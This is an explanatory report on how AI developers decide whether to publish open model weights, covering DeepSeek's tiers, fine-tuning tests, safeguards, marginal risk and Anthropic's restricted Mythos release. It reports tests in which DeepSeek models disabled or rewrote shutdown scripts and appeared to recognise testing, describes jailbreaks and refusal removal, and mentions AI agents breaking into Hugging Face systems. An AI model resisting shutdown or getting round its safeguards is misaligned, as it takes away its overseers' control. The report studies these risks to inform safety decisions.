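DeepSeek applies the strictest rule if a model reaches the closed frontier in any area, so the loss-of-control result decides which rule applies here, even though the model's average score would put it in L2, well below the closed frontier. The developer may publish the weights only if it can show a sufficient margin below the red line for loss of control. The model's low scores in chemistry and biology can't make up for an insufficient margin. The developer also has to reduce and analyse the cyber risk, even if the margin for loss of control is sufficient.

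The developer decides separately whether to host the model. If it finds that monitoring and limits on what the model can do unsupervised reduce the remaining risk enough, it could offer the model through its website and API while keeping the weights private.

According to Inc. Russia, a developer that can't show a margin could delay publishing the weights, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. Suppose it retrains the model and the score for loss of control falls from 60 to 52. That puts the model in L2 for both loss of control and cyberattacks, so the committee can approve the weights without the special L3 condition. But if a user can cheaply retrain the model back to 60, the developer has changed the tier without reducing the risk by much. It should base the tier on what the model can do after a serious attempt to restore the lost ability.

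A model's tier can also change while the model stays the same. If a competitor launches a closed model that scores 70 for loss of control, the original model, still at 60, drops from L3 to L2. The developer must still carry out a red-line analysis but no longer has to prove a margin. Similarly, when someone publishes a stronger open model, other models may fall from L2 to L1. But if a developer already has the strongest open model in an area, every improved successor will be in at least L2. L2 shrinks as open models catch up with closed ones, and would disappear if the best open model reached the closed frontier.

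The comparison with the closed reference can be imprecise. DeepSeek can test its own model without filters, but it usually has to test American competitors' models through an API, where filters and refusals may hide some of their abilities. This would make the closed frontier look weaker than it is and put DeepSeek's models in L3 sooner, so the error is on the side of caution.

### Testing without the developer's filters

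Before publishing weights, DeepSeek turns off its service-level safeguards and retests the model in all four areas, to test what a downloader will receive. ChinaTechNews and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe this as a requirement for every open-weight candidate, but IT之家 mentions it only for L2.

In an evaluation published in late November 2026, Concordia AI tested how much difference such filters make. The firm examined DeepSeek's flagship model, V4 Pro, in five areas of risk and compared the August release with the April one. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation but promised not to change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*.

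In one part of the evaluation, Concordia measured how often the model tried to rewrite a script that would shut it down, with and without the provider's guardrails. The model tried in 40% of tests without the guardrails and in 12% with them, which is 70% lower. Anyone considering only the hosted service would have seen less than a third of the rate that someone who downloaded the weights might encounter.

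The gap is stronger evidence if it comes from more tests. With 25 runs in each condition, there would be 10 attempts in one and 3 in the other, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time if the guardrails made no difference. With 100 runs in each, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. The rate also depends on the scenario, and an attempt to rewrite one script doesn't show that a model could escape from a well-secured computer. Concordia found only a "limited capacity" for self-replication and for deceiving the model's creators, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026).

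The August version was considerably safer than the April one, but Concordia warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could bypass the mechanisms that made it safer. Concordia is also not entirely independent of DeepSeek's policy, since it co-wrote the framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek uses. The promise not to interfere with the results makes the test more credible, but the commercial relationship remains.

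Another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, got a similar-looking result from a different experiment, but there the difference came from the instructions. When warned that shutdown was imminent, V4.1 Flash-1017 disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API in both conditions, so its results apply to the hosted model and don't establish how the weights would behave without DeepSeek's servers. The group received no funding or special access from DeepSeek. It cautioned that the model often appeared to recognize that it was being tested.

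In 2025 the US centre at NIST, then called CAISI, tested three older DeepSeek models by running their downloaded weights. Using publicly available jailbreak prompts, it obtained detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted tasks in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek models' own refusals were weak. The comparison with the American models is harder to interpret because three of the four had no public weights, and filters on their developers' servers may account for part of the difference.

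Even without filters, the model still has its trained refusals, so it may appear safe in this test even if it has the knowledge needed for a dangerous task. To find out what someone could achieve by removing the refusals and training the model further, the developer has to do both before publishing the weights.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. In 2025, OpenAI used it to estimate what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests, then published the weights of two models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, on 5 August.

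The researchers started from the larger model and assumed a well-funded attacker with considerable skill in training models. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to make the model comply with harmful requests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a programming environment on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

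OpenAI then compared the retrained models with other open-weight models and with o3, one of its own closed models. The retrained models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High level in both areas. That judgement did not depend on filters, so o3 was a suitable comparison for open weights. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological ability, but it did not substantially advance what people could already do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

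OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss crossed an absolute threshold and how much it added to existing open models. DeepSeek's tiers start by comparing a model with an open reference, and red lines apply when the model matches or overtakes it. Under DeepSeek's rules, gpt-oss would probably have been in L2 for biology, because it was slightly ahead of existing open models but behind the leading closed ones. OpenAI could have published it under either system, but DeepSeek's would have required a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

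OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model had not reached High. OpenAI also had METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang review the method. These outside reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The reviewers had a real chance to find mistakes before publication, but they could only advise on the method and had no power to stop the release.

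Worst-case fine-tuning is much better evidence about open weights than a test of the finished product, but "worst case" is an overstatement. OpenAI measured the most that its own staff could achieve with a given budget, set of methods and amount of time. An attacker may have better data or use a training technique invented a year later. If the fine-tuned model performs poorly, that is evidence that an attack is less likely to succeed, but it does not set an upper limit on the model's ability.

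Retraining also can't fix weaknesses in the tests that follow it, such as biology benchmarks that miss practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's retraining covered two areas of risk, but a developer following DeepSeek's policy would also have to consider manipulation and loss of control. It isn't obvious how to train a model for the worst case in those areas, since loss of control depends partly on what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave.

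The method also gives a team an incentive to stop early with a reassuring score, because the harder it tries to make its model dangerous, the more likely it is to find a reason to cancel the release. The team's report should therefore state how much computing power and data it used, and whether the model was still improving when training stopped. If the model was still improving, the final score reflects the limits of the team's resources more than those of the model.

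### Changing the weights before release

If a retrained model is too dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or try to make an attacker's work harder. The most direct way to hinder an attacker is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The attacker then has to teach the model that material, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to examine the documents that contained them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without noticeably harming unrelated abilities.

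The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the earlier methods in the comparison, which developers apply after the main training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so an attacker who has the right documents, or who connects the model to a search engine, can get round much of the protection. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out the missing information from the harmless science left in its training data.

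A filter that misses even a few dangerous documents may leave enough for a large model to learn from, while one that removes too much will damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). During training, they directed what the model learned from documents labelled as unwanted into a chosen part of the network, which they later removed. Unlabelled documents of the same kind tended to affect the same part. When the labels were imperfect, this method removed the unwanted knowledge with less damage to other abilities than filtering caused. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after RMU, a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. The experiments removed one language from a bilingual model and biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, so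 they are still a long way from a commercial system.

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, using the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had made for GPT-4o. It still ran the fine-tuning test. Combining the two is sensible, because filtering should make it harder to teach the model a dangerous skill, and the test gives some indication of whether it does.

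Tamper resistance aims to protect a model that already has dangerous knowledge. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusted the weights so that the attack would fail. The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in their tests. Later in 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, showed that small changes to the attack could defeat such safeguards. In some cases, repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed was enough. A developer should therefore not count tamper resistance towards a safety margin merely because one series of attacks failed.

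Cyber ability is particularly hard to remove. A developer can leave much of the literature on dangerous biological viruses out of the training data without affecting most customers, but the knowledge needed to repair a software flaw overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to exploit it. A strict filter could therefore make the model worse at ordinary programming, one of the main reasons people want it.

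Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno, which doesn't explain how they did so. If the companies trained the models to refuse, a user with the weights could probably undo that quickly, but the protection could last longer if they removed the ability during training. To justify publishing weights on this basis, either company would need to show that the reduction remains after fine-tuning and that the model still has the defensive skills that make open weights useful to security staff.

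### Other developers' rules

Meta set out its rules in the *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its staff start with catastrophic outcomes and work back to the abilities an attacker would need. If a model would significantly help an attacker reach such an outcome, Meta classes it as High risk and withholds it from everyone but a small group until it has reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable the outcome and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta classes the risk as Critical and stops development.

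Meta assesses Critical risk in the "proposed deployment context", so it can reach different conclusions about hosting a model and publishing its weights. But the word "uniquely" is open to wide interpretation. If a competitor has already published a model that enables the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. A DeepSeek model similarly drops a tier when a stronger open model appears.

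OpenAI has no separate tiers for open weights. It applies the High and Critical levels in its *Preparedness Framework*, and the gpt-oss tests show how it interprets them when no service-level safeguards are available. If a model reached High after retraining, it would need safeguards that still work after download, and research on tamper resistance suggests that OpenAI would struggle to provide them. High may therefore be close to a practical upper limit for open weights, unless OpenAI finds a protection that survives retraining.

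In 2024, the French developer Mistral signed the Seoul pledge to publish risk thresholds, but METR's 2025 comparison of 12 company policies did not include one from Mistral. The company has published the weights of many models but kept others private, including those of Mistral Medium 3, which it offered through an API in May 2025. Companies often withhold weights to protect revenue, so private weights are not evidence that a developer found a dangerous ability.

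The Chinese developer Moonshot AI did not sign the Seoul pledge and does not appear to have published a comparable policy for deciding whether to release weights. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence. The licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name, a condition about credit that is unrelated to dangerous abilities.

More Chinese developers are inviting outside tests, even when they haven't published rules for acting on the results. Tencent worked with Fangcun AI and Alice, an Israeli-American company, to examine the risks of its Hy4 model, and in September 2026 Z.ai worked with Concordia on its open-weight GLM models, Metro Libre reports. But DeepSeek's policy covers only its own models. If it keeps a model's weights private, customers who need to run a model on their own machines can choose open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others,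 Inc. Russia points out.

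## Whether withholding weights reduces risk

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because the model added little to what attackers could get from other open models. The additional risk a release creates is called marginal risk. To estimate it, a developer compares the harm it expects if it publishes the weights with the harm it expects if it doesn't. The second estimate has to include harm from models people can already use, from other tools such as search engines and hacking software, and from whatever other developers are likely to publish soon.

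Suppose criminals with existing tools carry out 10 serious attacks a year and would carry out 16 with a new model. If there is a 50% chance that a competitor will publish an equally capable model after six months, the expected number without the release is 11.5. The marginal risk of the release in the first year is then 4.5 attacks, compared with six if no competitor would publish such a model that year. Any attacks that defenders prevent with the new model reduce this risk further.

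The idea of marginal risk entered the debate over open models in late 2023, in a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford. In early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned it into a six-step assessment in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat, assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences handle it, looks for evidence that open models add risk, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. The researchers found too little evidence to estimate the marginal risk of open models properly. In July 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, used the same comparison and recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them.

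At that time, analysts often compared a model with a web search. Developers now mostly compare models with other models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and DeepSeek does in its tiers. This is easier to measure, but it can leave out the defences and does little to predict what other developers will publish next.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If the company with the most capable model keeps its weights private, the lag of open models roughly indicates how long it will be before people can download something similar. But if a company that already leads in open models, such as DeepSeek, holds back a model, attackers need only wait until another open developer, such as Alibaba or Moonshot, catches up with it.

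Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was then five months old.

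These scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. This is a generous test, and the average lag would have been six months if Epoch had simply required a higher score. Epoch also says the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

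AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability and estimates that two Chinese models lag the frontier by four to seven months. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

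AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking when it was new. On long attacks, V4 Pro is therefore more than seven months behind the best models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, however, because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

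The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, under October, of a 6 to 7 month lag on a separate cyber index.

| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
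| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

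The lag also depends on which part of an attack the test covers. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own scores, which put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but far behind at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had similarly mixed results in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed to produce an exploit that could run an attacker's code in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in an average of 20. But it completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, only three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten.

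These cyber figures don't measure how far open models lag in biology. AISI tested only hacking and warns against generalizing to other abilities. The lag in biology may well differ. A computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, so developers can train models on thousands of such tasks, but checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks. Dangerous biology is also easier to leave out of the training data than hacking knowledge.

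### The ratchet

Each release seems to add little risk if a similar open model will appear in a few months anyway, but a series of such releases could reach any level of danger in small steps. This can happen with a single developer, and it is harder to notice with several, because each can truthfully claim to have added only a little risk.

Suppose three labs use the same test of dangerous ability, and each will publish any model that scores at most 5 points above the best open model.

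| Release | Best open score before | New model | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, first model | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Lab B, first model | 55 | 60 | 10 |
| Lab C, first model | 60 | 65 | 15 |
| Lab A, second model | 65 | 70 | 20 |
| Lab B, second model | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Lab C, second model | 75 | 80 | 30 |

If the labs published only models that scored no higher than the best open one, the top open score would stay at 50. It rises only if a lab releases a model that scores slightly higher. A lab may do this on purpose, or by accident because nobody can measure dangerous ability to within a few points.

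An absolute red line is harder to keep when some labs don't adopt one. If all three labs draw one at 72, Lab B can't publish its second model, however little it adds to Lab A's. But if Lab C has no red line and publishes a model that scores 75, Labs A and B can argue that their own models at 75 would add almost nothing, and they lose customers for as long as they wait.

Some policies allow for that argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under DeepSeek's tiers, if a rival published a model above the line, DeepSeek could publish any weaker model under its standard procedures.

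Measurement error is a problem even if every lab uses the same capability threshold. Suppose six labs each have a model slightly above it, and each lab's tests have an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing the model. The chance that at least one lab publishes its weights is about 47%, and a single release lets anyone download a model above the threshold.

An absolute red line therefore stops the labs that keep to it, but the capability level of open models depends on the least cautious lab that can build a strong one. The marginal-risk test is still right about a single late release, because a second model at 75 adds little once Lab C's model is public. But the test should also include how a release affects other developers' decisions. Lab A's first model made Lab B's look harmless, so Lab A should count some of the later rise as part of its own marginal risk.

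### The case for publishing

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against prohibiting open weights, which Nvidia published. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later, and Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined even though they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

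The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also want many people to examine models and fix their weaknesses, as programmers do with open-source software. They worry that a few closed models would become single points of failure.

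Open-weight models are only partly comparable to open-source software. Maintainers can fix a flaw in a shared program, which makes everyone who installs the update safer, but an attacker can keep using the old copy of a model after a dangerous ability is found in it. The letter gives no measurements of the benefit to defenders, and many of its signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products that depend on open models.

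Better evidence came from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. After an AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried hosted models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending any stolen credentials to another company.

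CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Keeping OpenAI's weights private did not prevent this attack, and open weights helped with the defence.

Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that security teams should plan for hosted models to block their work. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being months behind the best closed models, so the incident supports publishing capable models but not necessarily the most capable ones. Providers could fix the refusals by relaxing their filters for security teams they have checked, but a company under attack would still have to send its secrets to someone else's server.

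### The case for withholding

A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse and act on it. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had been running downloaded weights, Anthropic would probably never have known, and it would have had no accounts to ban.

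Removing a downloaded model's refusals has become routine. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which refers to one method of doing this. AISI's testers got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks without needing to alter the model. They repeated the request a few times until it complied.

Open models can also be very cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt to attack AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4 Pro is less effective at these attacks, but repeated attempts partly make up for that, and nobody is monitoring them.

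In August, the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is limited evidence against open weights, because an open-source agent is a program that can also run on a closed model.

Withholding weights mainly gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. A head start of several months will do little to reduce risk if defenders find flaws but take too long to deliver the repairs. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not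 yet reached users.

A few months' delay may help much less in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued this in his reply to the July letter. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, withholding weights would substantially reduce this risk only if every capable developer withheld them for much longer than the current lag.

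Anthropic had not signed the letter, and because it sells closed models, some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and said a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

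Amodei also thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, and wanted rigorous tests before release to settle the question. Tests can measure what a model enables each side to do, but the balance between them also depends on how quickly companies will install fixes and governments will produce vaccines, which tests can't measure.

### Whether restraint sends users to Chinese models

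David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objected that limiting American models on tasks Chinese models already handle only makes the United States less competitive. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. That example concerns filters on hosted models, so it doesn't directly show any harm from withholding weights. But many users had already turned to Chinese open models by then. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes their growing adoption around the world, including in the United States.

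Sacks's argument is strong for abilities that Chinese open models already have. Withholding an equally capable American model denies attackers very little, and companies that need to run a model on their own machines will choose a Chinese one. The argument is much weaker for abilities found only in the best closed models. In the July tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. An attacker without the American weights had no equally good Chinese model to download.

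American companies may also be helping to shorten that gap by offering hosted access to their models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Amodei says that Chinese companies do this on an industrial scale and that it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent distillation, because it requires only the model's answers.

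### Whether export controls can reach published weights

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or information abroad. They are little use against weights already on the internet, because the US government cannot recall the copies. US export rules also generally exclude published information.

A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. Each stronger open release could therefore have freed more closed models from control, much like the ratchet among labs. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

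Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. He begins with a case involving hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The government could cut off access to the hosted models, though lawful users lost access too, but it has no comparable power over a model file that people have downloaded.

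The government could instead require a licence before a developer publishes its weights, but that would bind only developers subject to American law. Restricting the supply of advanced chips is a more practical way to limit Chinese developers. Amodei supports tighter chip controls because he believes that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Such controls could weaken or delay the next Chinese open model.

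## How restricted release works and how access widens

Holding back a model's weights gives defenders a head start only if some of them can use the model in the meantime. In a restricted release, the developer lets selected organisations use a hosted model, often with weaker filters than the public gets. The developer has to decide who may join, what they may do with the model, how closely to monitor them, and how to add or remove participants later.

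### The parts of a restricted release

Anthropic considers the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos models too dangerous to offer everyone without filters, and it publishes detailed rules for them. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, revised on 6 October 2026, gives security professionals three levels of access to Mythos and Anthropic's other recent models.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
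|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

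An individual applicant needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access it must also show that it does red teaming, for instance with a professional accreditation or a redacted report of an earlier test. These checks give Anthropic information it can't get from a request, since a prompt for a working exploit may look the same whether it comes from a bank's own testers or from criminals who want to rob the bank.

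Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients. If it offers a managed service, it may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

Participants must normally let Anthropic keep their data (for 30 days with Mythos models) so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption can use the models internally without data retention. The exemption protects confidential work, but leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if an employee misuses the account.

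Only the cyber filters change from tier to tier. The biology filters still apply to a team with Specialized Access, and Anthropic runs a separate programme for life scientists.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds its user quota, all its workspaces automatically lose the special access until it is back within the quota. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) makes general release of Mythos-level abilities conditional on "highly robust safeguards", but gives no score that the safeguards must reach.

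### Project Glasswing

These rules grew out of a much smaller programme. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. It also announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

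By then, according to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

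Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that after a month, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, although the count also depends on how hard Mozilla looked each time.

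Repairs fell far behind in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Outside security firms reproduce some of the flaws and write the reports, but Anthropic has sent most reports straight to the projects' maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The maintainers, often volunteers, then have to design and publish a fix. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The table compares the figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with those Anthropic gave in November.

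| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In May, Anthropic could fairly say it was too early to judge, because the industry allows 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw. By late August, that period had expired for every report it had sent by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, they would cover only 39% of the reports. The number of repairs may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic had sent by November without an outside check may also be false alarms that need no patch.

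Outsiders have found problems in the published record. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 421. He also found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's own figures also suggest that its models overrate severity. Reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed that severity for 62.4%. The headline count of 10,000 serious flaws may therefore be too high if partners relied on the model's ratings.

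On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

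### One model under two sets of safeguards

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which runs without Fable's cyber filters. The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a Fable user asks about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on.

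This gives the public most of the model's abilities without the developer having to train a second model. But anyone who gets past all of Fable's cyber filters has, in effect, Mythos. Anthropic paid outside hackers to attack the classifiers, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days after the launch, the US government issued the export order that led Anthropic to disable both versions for all customers. Anthropic said the order arrived at 5.21 pm (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Kahn reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

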